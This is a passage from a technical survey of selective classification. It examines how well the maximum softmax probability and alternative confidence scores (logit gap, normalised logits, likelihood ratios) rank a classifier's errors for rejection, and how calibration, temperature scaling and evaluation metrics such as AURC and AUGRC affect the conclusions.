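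A language model that sorts questions by topic gave a similar result, with an estimated grouping loss of 0.000 on topics from its training and 0.015 on new ones. For both images and text, the evidence of grouping loss comes mainly from inputs unlike the training data, where a user is most likely to need a reliable score.

### The cost of grouping inputs with different risks

How much the grouping loss matters depends on the rejection cost. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, study decisions between two actions, which include accepting or rejecting a network's label. They prove that thresholding the recalibrated score is the best rule that uses only the score. They then bound how much worse it can be than a rule that knows the true probability for each input. Let $V$ be the variance of $g(x)$ among inputs with a given MSP, and let $d$ be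 the distance between their average accuracy and the cut-off, $1-c$. The extra cost of accepting or rejecting them all together is at most

$$\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{V+d^2}-d\right).$$

For the two groups with accuracies of 95% and 65%, $V$ is 0.0225:

| Rejection cost $c$ | Best decisions | Extra cost of treating the groups alike | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | accept the first group only | 0.075 | 0.075 |
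| 0.25 | accept the first group only | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| 0.40 | accept both groups | 0 | 0.025 |

The extra loss is largest when the average accuracy equals the cut-off. It is zero at $c=0.4$ because accepting is then right for both groups, even though their risks still differ.

Similarly, miscalibration does harm only where it puts a score on the wrong side of the threshold. The 2025 paper shows that if accuracy never falls as the score rises, moving the threshold works as well as recalibrating.

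Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested these results with six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets, using 11 decision thresholds. The estimated harm to decisions from miscalibration explained most of the variation in how much recalibration helped ($r^2 = 0.88$), while the usual calibration errors predicted it poorly. The estimated harm from grouping loss predicted the further benefit of fine-tuning and similar methods less well ($r^2$ of about 0.5), but no standard measure had an $r^2$ above 0.1. A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence that a system makes good decisions.

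### If every estimate is nearly right

Calibration controls averages, so it cannot limit the error at a single input. A stronger assumption is that every estimated probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth:

$$|\hat p_k(x)-\eta_k(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every class } k \text{ and input } x .$$

The MSP is then within $\varepsilon$ of the largest true probability. If class $k$ has the largest output, then $\max_j \hat p_j = \hat p_k \le \eta_k+\varepsilon \le \max_j\eta_j+\varepsilon$, and exchanging $\hat p$ and $\eta$ gives the bound in the other direction. Write $r^*(x)$ for the conditional Bayes risk. If $r^*(x)$ exceeds $r^*(x')$ by more than $2\varepsilon$, then

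$$1-\text{MSP}(x) \;\ge\; r^*(x)-\varepsilon \;>\; r^*(x')+\varepsilon \;\ge\; 1-\text{MSP}(x').$$

The score therefore ranks these two inputs correctly. It can misrank a pair only if their Bayes risks differ by less than $2\varepsilon$.

The conditional Bayes risks of the clear, rainy, dim and foggy photographs were 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, the score must order all four kinds correctly. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, it may confuse clear photographs with rainy ones, but it still ranks both as safer than dim ones, and dim ones as safer than foggy ones. With $\varepsilon=0.08$, it may also confuse dim photographs with foggy ones. The bound of $2\varepsilon$ cannot be improved, because the two groups with an MSP of 0.8 have tied scores even though their risks differ by 0.30, twice the 0.15 error in their estimates.

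The same bound holds for the network's actual error probability, because the MSP is also within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability of the predicted class. If the network's top class is not the most probable one, its excess risk is at most $2\varepsilon$. For a given label, Chow's rule can wrongly accept or reject only if the true error probability is within $\varepsilon$ of $c$, so the mistake adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the risk.

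No test on ordinary labelled data can establish such an $\varepsilon$ for every input, because most inputs appear once, with one label. The average squared difference between the MSP and $g(x)$, which is the sum of the calibration and grouping losses, gives a weaker guarantee. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs where the two differ by at least $\varepsilon$ is at most this sum divided by $\varepsilon^2$. If the sum were 0.0025, for example, the MSP would be off by 0.1 or more for at most a quarter of inputs. But the available estimates of grouping loss are lower bounds, so they can show that a network's scores are unreliable but not that they are reliable.

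### One threshold per class

Inputs with the same MSP can differ in risk depending on their predicted label. Because the system knows that label, a separate threshold for each class can correct the decisions, as it did for the network that was overconfident about dim photographs.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) illustrates the need for separate reject thresholds for each class, using two classes whose measurements follow overlapping bell curves. The estimated probabilities are accurate where the classes are well separated, but in the overlap they are too high for one class and too low for the other. A single threshold then wrongly accepts some inputs from the overestimated class and wrongly rejects some from the underestimated class. Raising it corrects the first mistake but worsens the second, so the optimal decisions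 can't come from a single threshold and instead need a higher one for the overestimated class and a lower one for the other.

They conclude that significant errors in the probabilities make a single threshold suboptimal. This is too general, since it does not hold for errors that preserve the order of the risks. They also state a theorem that, for any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as a single threshold. The theorem does not guarantee an improvement, since setting all the class thresholds to the same value satisfies it. Whether separate thresholds help depends on whether the errors differ between classes.

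To choose the thresholds, Fumera and colleagues start with values low enough to accept everything. At each step, their algorithm tries raising each threshold by various amounts and keeps the change that gains the most accuracy per additional rejection. It stops when no further change improves accuracy within the permitted rejection rate, and it may miss the best combination of thresholds.

Fumera and colleagues tested it on 10,944 pixels from optical and radar images of farmland in England, which two classifiers sorted into five classes, such as potatoes, carrots and bare soil. One classifier used the 21 nearest training examples and the other was a small neural network. For both, class thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at rejection rates up to 20%. But they chose the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to measure accuracy. Five adjustable thresholds can fit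 chance patterns in a test set more closely than one can, so part of the improvement may not carry over to new images.

The system needs more information to separate inputs that share both a score and a predicted label. In the 2025 paper, Perez-Lebel and colleagues use the regions from their grouping-loss estimate, replacing each score with the accuracy measured for inputs in the same bin and region. If these measurements are accurate, the resulting decisions are at least as good as those from ordinary recalibration. In the hate-speech experiments, the method used less computation than fine-tuning but gave smaller improvements. Very small regions contain too few examples to measure accuracy reliably, which limits how finely the method can divide the inputs.

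## How well the score finds errors in trained networks

Rejecting by 1−MSP is optimal if the score ranks inputs by their true error probabilities. Researchers can't check this ranking input by input, so they compare the MSP with other scores on labeled test images.

### Comparisons with newer scores

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) ran one of the broadest comparisons in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They observe that four research fields, including misclassification detection, selective classification and OOD detection, all aim to catch a classifier's mistakes but test their methods differently. They ran the same tests on scores from all four fields, using six image datasets and usually averaging over five training runs. Besides ordinary test images, they used artificially corrupted images, images of new classes, and sub-class shifts, in which a familiar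 class appears in an unfamiliar form, such as a kind of ape that was absent from training.

The table gives the AURC in percent for some of these scores on convolutional networks, a standard design for images. The image shifts are sub-class shifts, except for CIFAR-10, where they are corruptions.

| Test images | MSP | MSP with dropout | Largest logit | ConfidNet | DeepGamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
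| iWildCam, ordinary | 6.2 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 14.3 | 10.1 |
| iWildCam, shifted | 7.0 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 14.4 | 8.9 |
| BREEDS, ordinary | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 1.10 |
| BREEDS, shifted | 17.5 | 17.3 | 18.8 | 17.6 | 18.5 |
| CAMELYON, ordinary | 1.01 | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| CAMELYON, shifted | 14.3 | 15.1 | 14.3 | 13.2 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 7.0 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100, shifted | 23.0 | 21.7 | 23.3 | 23.2 | 37.6 |
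| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.3 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife cameras, BREEDS regroups ImageNet classes, and CAMELYON contains microscope images of tissue. The dropout version of the MSP averages the softmax outputs of 50 Monte Carlo dropout runs. ConfidNet adds a second network that predicts how much probability the classifier gave to the true class. DeepGamblers trains the classifier with an extra option to abstain and uses the output for that option as the score.

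Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. But they count both the plain MSP and its dropout version as the baseline. The plain MSP is not the best score in any row of the table, and the dropout version beats it in nine of the ten rows, partly because averaging can make the classifier more accurate. The case for the MSP is that the other methods are unreliable. For example, ConfidNet's AURC is half the plain MSP's on ordinary CAMELYON images but more than twice the MSP's on iWildCam.

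Dropout can also make results worse. When Jaeger and colleagues repeated the tests with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, dropout raised the AURC on shifted CAMELYON images from 6.3% to 30.4%. They also tested a score from OOD detection, the Mahalanobis distance between an image's internal features and those of the training classes. It did worse than the MSP on the ordinary images of all six datasets, although scores of this kind often did better on images of new classes.

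On ordinary test images, the MSP's AUROC for detecting errors was between 87% and 94% for the convolutional networks and between 80% and 96% for the transformer. These figures depend on numerical precision, because a computer may round an MSP very close to one to exactly one, which creates ties among the most confident answers. With the usual 32-bit numbers, this happened to 82% of CIFAR-10 images on the transformer. The AUROC fell from 94.9% to 85.9%, and the AURC rose from 0.10% to 0.35%. The Mahalanobis distance had an AURC of 0.15%, so the MSP did better in this comparison only because Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit numbers.

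In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. They used the same architecture and the same dropout during training for every score, so that differences in training would not affect the comparison. No score consistently beat the softmax baseline, and the result was the same when they repeated the tests on two other architectures with the methods that need less computation. Ensembles of three networks classified the images better than single networks on every dataset, but their confidence scores were not consistently better at separating errors from correct predictions.

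In two of the six tasks, the baseline score was the probability of the predicted class, which can differ from the MSP. These tasks had two classes, and Bernhardt and colleagues moved the decision threshold away from 0.5 to control false alarms for disease, so the predicted class could have a probability below 0.5.

The baseline's AUROC was above 75% on every dataset, so it would help a hospital decide which images to send to a doctor. However, it would not catch most errors without also flagging many images the classifier had labelled correctly. Bernhardt and colleagues set each threshold to flag 20% of those correctly labelled images, and they describe the share of errors still missed as very high on most datasets.

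### Which networks rank their errors well

Both comparisons kept the networks fixed and varied the score. In *What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) instead applied the MSP to 523 ImageNet classifiers trained by others. The classifiers' results differed widely. One vision transformer reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images it was most confident about, and 95% on the top 80%. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, did not reach either accuracy, however few of its most confident predictions were counted.

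Galil and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed in only one training technique, and found that the choice of technique clearly affected the AUROC. Knowledge distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network, nearly always raised it. Distillation helped more than pretraining on a larger dataset, adversarial training or semi-supervised training. Students often ranked their errors better than their teachers did, sometimes much better.

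A group of vision transformers trained with particular recipes had the best results, and the EfficientNet-V2 and GENet families had the worst. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on distillation, because models from different families usually differ in both architecture and training.

A network's size and accuracy are poor guides to how well its MSP ranks errors. In the DLA family, larger and more accurate networks ranked their errors better but were less well calibrated. In the XCiT family, larger networks were better calibrated but ranked their errors worse. The most accurate network may therefore have an MSP that is less useful for rejection.

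### How the verdict depends on the metric

Jaeger and colleagues used AURC as their main measure, while Bernhardt and colleagues used AUROC, and each group had a reason to distrust the other's choice. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so an ensemble could look like a better error detector only because it makes fewer errors.

AUROC has the opposite problem, because it ignores accuracy. Some methods change the classifier, so different methods can be tested on different sets of errors. Jaeger and colleagues note that extra errors can raise a method's AUROC if they are easy to detect, as deliberate mislabelling did for the foggy photographs. In their CIFAR tests, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than the dropout version of the MSP. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout version had a lower AURC than ConfidNet on both CIFAR-10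 and CIFAR-100.

Several of the same researchers later criticized AURC as well, arguing in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) that it gives too much weight to confident errors. At low coverage the system has accepted few inputs, so an error near the top of the ranking makes the selective risk very high. They propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, rather than by the number of accepted inputs. The result, called generalized risk, is the share of inputs that the system accepts and mislabels, which is the error rate $E$ in Chow's analysis. The area under its curve against coverage is the AUGRC.

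The AUGRC has a simple relation to the AUROC. An error adds to the area in proportion to the share of inputs ranked as less confident than it, because the system accepts the error at all higher coverages. A correct answer ranks as less confident than an error with probability $1-\text{AUROC}$, and another error does so half the time. If the overall error rate is $e$, then on a large test set

$$\text{AUGRC} = e(1-e)(1-\text{AUROC}) + \tfrac12 e^2 .$$

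For a given error rate, AUGRC and AUROC rank scores in the same order. For a given AUROC, AUGRC falls as the classifier becomes more accurate.

Three small systems that each label ten photographs show how much the choice matters. The table lists their results from most to least confident, with ✓ for a correct label and ✗ for an error.

| System | Results in order of confidence | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
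|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✗ | 67% | 0.324 | 0.13 |
| Q | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✗ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ | 62% | 0.183 | 0.14 |
| R | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 44% | 0.085 | 0.06 |

AUROC ranks P first, Q second and R last. AURC reverses this order. AUGRC also ranks R first, because R makes only one error, but it ranks P above Q.

P and Q are equally accurate, so they differ only in how they rank their errors. P has the higher AUROC but a much worse AURC, because its most confident label is wrong. Traub and colleagues consider this a defect because a measure should improve when the ranking improves and accuracy stays the same. Whether it is a defect depends on how the system is used. A user who accepts only the four most confident answers faces a selective risk of 25% with P and 0% with Q. For a user who accepts eight, the risk is 12.5% with P and 37.5% with Q. AURC suits a user who may accept very few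 answers, for whom a confident error is especially harmful.

Traub and colleagues evaluated 13 confidence scores on six datasets and found that replacing AURC with AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five of them. So the finding that no score is best everywhere is more reliable than any score's exact rank in a benchmark.

Galil and colleagues recommend choosing the measure to suit the application. If the application requires a certain accuracy, the natural measure is the highest coverage at which the system achieves it. For example, EfficientNet-V2-XL has higher accuracy and lower AURC than the small vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM. But the transformer exceeds 95% accuracy at every coverage below 50%, while EfficientNet-V2-XL doesn't exceed 95% at any coverage.

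These disagreements arise when scores are imperfect or when different classifiers are compared. For a single classifier, ranking inputs by their true error probability is optimal under all three measures. This ranking gives the lowest selective risk at every coverage, so it minimises both AURC and AUGRC. By the formula above, it also maximises AUROC.

Calibration error cannot replace any of these metrics, because it can change while the ranking stays the same. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated a calibrated model and an overconfident one with the same labels and ranking. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the first and 0.45 for the second, but both had an AUROC of 82%.

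### Likelihood-ratio scores under covariate shift

Heng and Soh also looked for scores that work better under covariate shift. They estimate the density ratio that is optimal by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, using training examples the classifier labels correctly and examples it gets wrong. A new input scores high if its internal features are closer to the correct group than to the wrong one.

One version, Δ-KNN, measures the distance to the nearest examples in each group. Another, Δ-MDS, fits normal distributions to the features of each group and measures the distance to the closest class centre. Heng and Soh also add each version to a score based on the logits, usually the gap between the two largest logits.

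The experiments tested the scores on mixtures of ordinary ImageNet images and shifted ones, such as sketches, corrupted images and newly collected photographs. The classifiers were CLIP (which compares an image with written descriptions of the classes), EVA (a large vision transformer) and ResNet-50 (an older, smaller network). The experiments also included a language model that classifies Amazon reviews. The table gives the average AURC in percent for the image classifiers, and the AURC on the shifted test set for the reviews.

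| Classifier | MSP | Logit gap | Best ratio score alone | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 8.43 | 5.67 | 5.89 | 5.01 |
| EVA | 5.43 | 4.11 | 4.18 | 3.86 |
| ResNet-50 | 16.5 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 15.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 13.9 | 14.1 | 14.2 | 13.6 |

The best combination beats the MSP in every row, lowering the AURC by 41% for CLIP and 29% for EVA, but by only 4% for ResNet-50 and 2% for the reviews. On its own, the best ratio score is worse than the MSP in the last two rows. For ResNet-50 on sketches, the MSP beats every other score, including the combinations.

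The logit gap alone provides about four fifths of the improvement for CLIP and EVA. It uses the same outputs as the MSP and requires no stored training examples. The improvement also occurs on ordinary ImageNet images, where CLIP's AURC fell from 9.08% with the MSP to 4.83% with the logit gap and 3.98% with the best combination. These experiments therefore show that the MSP can rank errors poorly in some large models, with or without a shift, but they are weaker evidence that likelihood ratios have a particular advantage under shift.

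The theory does not guarantee such an advantage either. The lemma concerns the densities of the inputs the system will receive in use, while Heng and Soh estimate those densities from ordinary training data. If a shift makes the classifier fail on images that resemble those it previously classified correctly, the estimated ratio will be wrong too.

### Vision-language models

CLIP can classify images without training on the dataset in question, so it provides a different test of the MSP. In *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025) compared several scores on two smaller CLIP models. As logits, they used the similarity between an image and each class name, multiplied by 100. The MSP's AUROC was 86% and 89% on CIFAR-10, 81% for both models on CIFAR-100, and 79% for both on ImageNet.

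One alternative, DOCTOR, ranks inputs by $(1-\sum_k \hat p_k^2)/\sum_k \hat p_k^2$, which gives the same order as the Brier-loss score, $1-\sum_k\hat p_k^2$. The derivation favours the MSP when the loss counts errors, but in six comparisons the two scores' AUROCs never differed by much more than one point. The MSP's was higher in four and DOCTOR's in two. Nguyen and colleagues used ODIN's large temperature without its changes to the image. The temperature had helped ODIN detect OOD images, but it lowered the AUROC for detecting errors by 2 to 9 points.

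The same paper also proposes ORCA, a score that uses CLIP to compare an image with visual features as well as class names. A language model lists several features for each class, such as a camel's humps and shaggy coat, and ORCA finds the ones that best match the image across all classes. Its confidence is high if most of them belong to the predicted class. The version that gives more weight to the best matches had an AUROC of 80.6% and 80.9% for the two models on ImageNet, compared with 78.9% and 79.4% for the MSP computed from class names.

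Most of this improvement came from the descriptions, not the new score. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged the similarities of each class's features and computed an ordinary MSP from the averages, they got 80.1% and 80.8%. However, at the threshold that accepted 95% of correct labels on CIFAR-10, one model accepted 51% of its errors with a simpler version of ORCA, compared with 59% with the MSP. On ImageNet, the same model accepted about 70% of its errors with either score.

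The small differences here are consistent with the large ones that Heng and Soh found for CLIP, because Nguyen and colleagues used smaller models and did not test the logit gap, which produced most of the improvement in the other experiments. In these comparisons, the MSP is hard to beat on conventional classifiers and small CLIP models, but the logit gap is clearly better on at least two large pretrained models.

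### A threshold that failed at other hospitals

Even when MSP ranks correct predictions above errors, a threshold chosen on one dataset may not work on new data. In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026) used images from two eye hospitals in Bangladesh to train networks that sort photographs of the retina into nine classes, such as glaucoma, diabetic retinopathy and healthy. They averaged the probabilities of three networks and used validation images from the same source to set an MSP threshold at which the accepted labels would be 95% accurate.

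They then applied the threshold unchanged to test images from the same source and to two outside collections, JSIEC and RFMiD. They kept only the outside images whose diagnosis was among the nine classes, so the correct label was always one the system could give.

| Test images | Accuracy without rejection | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted labels | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 90.9% | 88% | 94.7% | 87% |
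| JSIEC | 77.3% | 67% | 85.0% | 75% |
| RFMiD | 57.5% | 59% | 66.5% | 68% |

The system almost met its target error rate on familiar data, but on the outside images from RFMiD, a third of the accepted labels were wrong, nearly seven times the target. The MSP did respond to the change, since the system rejected far more images than before, but it needed to reject many more to meet the target. The collections may have differed in cameras, class frequencies and labelling practices, so the result does not isolate the effect of appearance alone.

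Moving the threshold would have solved only part of the problem. Sourav and colleagues report that the highest coverage at which the accepted labels would have been at least 90% accurate was 52% for JSIEC but only 14% for RFMiD, where the ranking had deteriorated more. Finding these coverage levels requires knowing the correct diagnoses.

Much of the poor performance on RFMiD came from healthy eyes that the networks misclassified as glaucoma. None of the RFMiD images in the test was labeled glaucoma, so every glaucoma prediction was an error. When Sourav and colleagues restricted predictions to the seven diagnoses that occurred in those images and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one, the AUROC rose from 68% to 83%, and the coverage at 90% accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. However, a hospital would rarely know in advance which diagnoses to rule out.

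## Why the score misranks errors and what improves the ranking

A perfect ranking would place every correct label ahead of every error. If a network labels 80% of inputs correctly, a perfect ranking gives 100% accuracy on accepted inputs at any coverage up to 80%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines the selective classification gap at each coverage as the accuracy a perfect ranking would give on accepted inputs minus the accuracy the system reaches.

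No score can close the whole gap, because a perfect ranking requires knowing which labels are wrong. Even a score that uses the true probabilities leaves a gap of 0.079 for the clear, rainy, dim and foggy photographs (an AURC of 0.106, compared with 0.027 for a perfect ranking).

### Five sources of the gap

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources. Some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best label is sometimes wrong (label noise). The network may choose a less probable class (model error), or its score may rank a riskier input as safer (ranking error). A finite test set adds sampling noise, and the last source includes distribution shift and imperfect training.

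They varied several of these sources in experiments. On a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, adding noise that made the crescents overlap lowered accuracy at a given coverage. Accuracy was also lower on the CIFAR images whose human labellers disagreed most. On CIFAR-100 and on photographs of 196 car models, larger networks came closer to a perfect ranking than a small one. Corrupting CIFAR-10 images widened the gap from a perfect ranking, from an area of 0.004 on clean images to 0.106 at the highest severity, according to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the study. These comparisons do not isolate the ranking, because noise, small networks and corruption also make the classifier less accurate, and the area of the gap depends on accuracy too.

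Another experiment on CIFAR-100 compared the plain MSP with temperature scaling, self-adaptive training and an ensemble. Self-adaptive training gradually replaces the training labels that the network has low confidence in with the network's own predictions. The ensemble averages the predictions of five separately trained networks. Each cell of the table gives the area of the gap, then the calibration error (the average difference between MSP and accuracy).

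| Network | MSP | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.086 / 14.2% | 0.085 / 0.8% | 0.081 / 11.6% | 0.065 / 1.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.033 / 5.2% | 0.033 / 4.5% | 0.028 / 3.4% | 0.026 / 2.6% |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.031 / 6.6% | 0.032 / 5.0% | 0.028 / 4.6% | 0.026 / 3.0% |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error and left the gap almost unchanged.

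### An exact split of the selective risk

The theorem behind this account bounds the gap by the sum of its sources, but the printed definition of model error is wrong. For two classes, 0 and 1, Rabanser and Papernot define it as the average of $|\eta_h(x)-\eta(x)|$ over accepted inputs, where $\eta(x)$ is the probability of class 1 and $\eta_h(x)$ is the probability that the network's label is correct. Suppose class 1 has probability 0.2 at every input. The optimal classifier always answers 0 and is right with probability 0.8, so its model error is $|0.8-0.2|=0.6$. The worst classifier always answers 1 and is right with probability 0.2, so its model error is $|0.2-0.2|=0$.

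The theorem fails for this second classifier. Its accuracy is 20%, so a perfect ranking would reach 100% accuracy at 20% coverage, and the gap is 0.8. The label noise is 0.2, and the model error and ranking error are both zero, so the bound is 0.2.

Replacing the printed term with the excess risk fixes the problem and gives an equality for the selective risk. If $A$ is the set of accepted inputs, then for any number of classes

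$$P(\hat y \neq Y \mid A) = \mathbb{E}\big[1-\max_k\eta_k(X) \mid A\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\max_k\eta_k(X)-\eta_{\hat y}(X) \mid A\big].$$

The first term is the average Bayes risk of the accepted inputs, and the second is their average excess risk. For the classifier that always answers 1, the terms are 0.2 and 0.6, which add up to its error rate of 0.8.

This sum already includes ranking error, because the ranking determines which inputs are in $A$. Ranking error is the difference between the selective risk and that of the best set of the same size. When overconfidence about the dim photographs made a network accept them instead of the rainy ones, its selective risk rose from 7.5% to 17.5%, all of it Bayes risk, so the ranking error is 10 percentage points. The theorem adds these 10 points to the other two terms, which counts them twice and gives a bound of 27.5% for a gap of 17.5%.

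### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Many networks are overconfident, meaning their average MSP is higher than their accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) drew attention to the problem and proposed temperature scaling as a remedy. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) summarises the explanation that developers tune networks for accuracy on held-out data rather than for cross-entropy, so a network can overfit the cross-entropy while its accuracy still improves.

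Once a network labels a training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by enlarging the logits. If the first class is correct, doubling the logits (2, 1, 0) leaves the predicted label unchanged but cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14. Cattelan and Silva cite a 2022 study by Wei and colleagues that observed this growth during training.

The calibration errors of 5 to 14 percentage points in the CIFAR-100 table are more recent evidence that the MSP can be far from accuracy, although they do not show whether it is too high or too low. Overconfidence alone need not harm the ranking. Cattelan and Silva found that networks with very high MSPs tended to rank errors well, while the networks that ranked them badly tended to be underconfident. This contradicted their expectation that overconfidence would explain the bad rankings.

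Temperature scaling divides the logits by a temperature $T$, usually the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out labelled data. Writing $d_j$ for the gap between the largest logit and the logit of another class $j$, the MSP becomes

$$\text{MSP}_T = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{-d_j/T}} .$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the MSP and one below 1 raises it. With two classes, the MSP at any temperature increases with the gap between the two logits, so changing the temperature doesn't change how the inputs are ranked.

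With more classes, the order can change. Compare two inputs with three classes each:

| Logits | MSP at $T=1$ | MSP at $T=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, −10) | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| (3, 1.6, 1.6) | 0.67 | 0.89 |

The first input has one close competitor and the second has two that are slightly further behind. Lowering the temperature gives more weight to the closest competitor, so the second input has the higher MSP once $T$ is below about 0.58. As $T$ approaches zero, the MSP ranks inputs by the gap between their two largest logits. At very high temperatures, it ranks them by the average gap between the largest logit and those of all other classes, most of which may be irrelevant. This may be why ODIN's large temperature made error detection worse for CLIP.

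Rabanser lists temperature scaling among the methods that preserve the order of the scores, then adds that it can swap inputs whose runner-up gaps are extremely small. But the gaps in the example are 1 and 1.4. In the later paper, Rabanser and Papernot give a similar example but argue that swaps affect only a "vanishingly small subset" of inputs, because two inputs have equal scores only at isolated temperatures. This does not follow, since two inputs that tie at $T=0.58$ remain swapped at lower temperatures. Scaling can therefore swap every pair that ties at a temperature between 1 and the chosen one.

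How much the ranking changes in practice depends on the network and on how the temperature is chosen. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the area of the gap changed by at most 0.001. Cattelan and Silva found much larger effects among 84 ImageNet classifiers. They measured the ranking by a normalised AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one:

$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC}-\text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}{\text{error rate}-\text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}} .$$

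For the six photographs used earlier to illustrate the measures, this is (0.186 − 0.089)/(0.333 − 0.089), or 0.40.

The table gives results for EfficientNet-V2-XL, which ranked its errors especially badly, and for VGG16, an older and less accurate network. The last column is the average improvement over the MSP across all 84 networks. Improvements below 0.01 and all losses count as zero in this average, assuming a user would go back to the MSP when a new score did not help.

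| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 | – |
| MSP, temperature chosen by cross-entropy | 0.351 | 0.185 | 0.037 |
| MSP, temperature chosen by AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.058 |
| Sum of squared probabilities | 0.449 | 0.186 | 0 |
| Gap between the two largest logits | 0.194 | 0.205 | 0.055 |
| MSP of normalised logits | 0.173 | 0.184 | 0.068 |
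| Largest normalised logit | 0.169 | 0.202 | 0.069 |

Choosing the temperature to improve the ranking more than halved EfficientNet-V2-XL's NAURC but did nothing for VGG16. Choosing the temperature to minimize cross-entropy, as is usual for calibration, gave a much smaller improvement. The best temperature for calibration can therefore differ from the best one for rejecting errors.

Other calibration methods can make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives all inputs in a range of MSPs the same score, which discards their order. To improve the ranking, Rabanser's thesis recommends some forms of binning and separate adjustments for each class's logit. Rabanser's later paper with Papernot advises against both, citing experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues in which these methods lowered the AUROC.

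### Logit gaps and normalised logits

The logit gap, also called the logit margin, ignores every class except the top two. This helps when a network spreads too much probability over classes that are clearly wrong. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives one image a top probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally among the other 999. It gives a second image 0.6 for the top class and 0.4 for the runner-up. The MSP ranks the second image as safer. But the logit gap is 6.9 for the first and only 0.4 for the second, which reverses the order. If the small probabilities in the first image are an artefact of training, the logit gap's order is the correct one, because no other class is a plausible alternative.

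Cattelan and Silva's own method also reduces the influence of unlikely classes. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the average logit from every logit.
2. Divide the results by their $p$-norm, $(\sum_k |z_k|^p)^{1/p}$, where a larger $p$ gives more weight to the largest values.
3. Use the largest result as the confidence score.

They chose $p$ by computing the AURC on labelled images held out from training, and fewer than 500 images were enough for a nearly optimal choice on ImageNet. The method lowered EfficientNet-V2-XL's NAURC by 62%. That network could not reach a 2% error rate at any coverage with the MSP, but it did so at 55% coverage with the new score.

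The improvements were considerable for 58 of the 84 networks. For the other 26, none of the alternatives clearly beat the MSP, and switching to the logit gap can do harm, as it did for VGG16. Cattelan and Silva suggest that the MSP is hard to improve when training has minimised the cross-entropy, because training would already have found any simple adjustment of the logits that lowered the loss.

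Galil and colleagues had found that a network's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it ranked its errors. After Cattelan and Silva tuned the score for each network, the more accurate networks almost always had the lower AURC. The logits of many networks that had seemed unable to separate their errors from correct predictions therefore contained the necessary information, but the MSP used it badly.

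The improvement also holds for some corrupted images. One ResNet-50 labelled 80.8% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, but only 58.9% of images at the second of five levels of corruption. To bring accuracy on the images it kept back to 80.8%, it could keep only 52.3% of the corrupted images using the MSP, compared with 58.6% using the largest normalised logit. Cattelan and Silva had tuned the method only on uncorrupted images.

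### Why label smoothing can raise accuracy but harm the ranking

Label smoothing is a likely cause of the underconfidence. It mixes the usual training target, 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, with equal probabilities for all classes. With three classes and a smoothing strength $\alpha$ of 0.1, the target for a car becomes (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). This discourages extreme outputs, which can reduce overfitting and improve accuracy.

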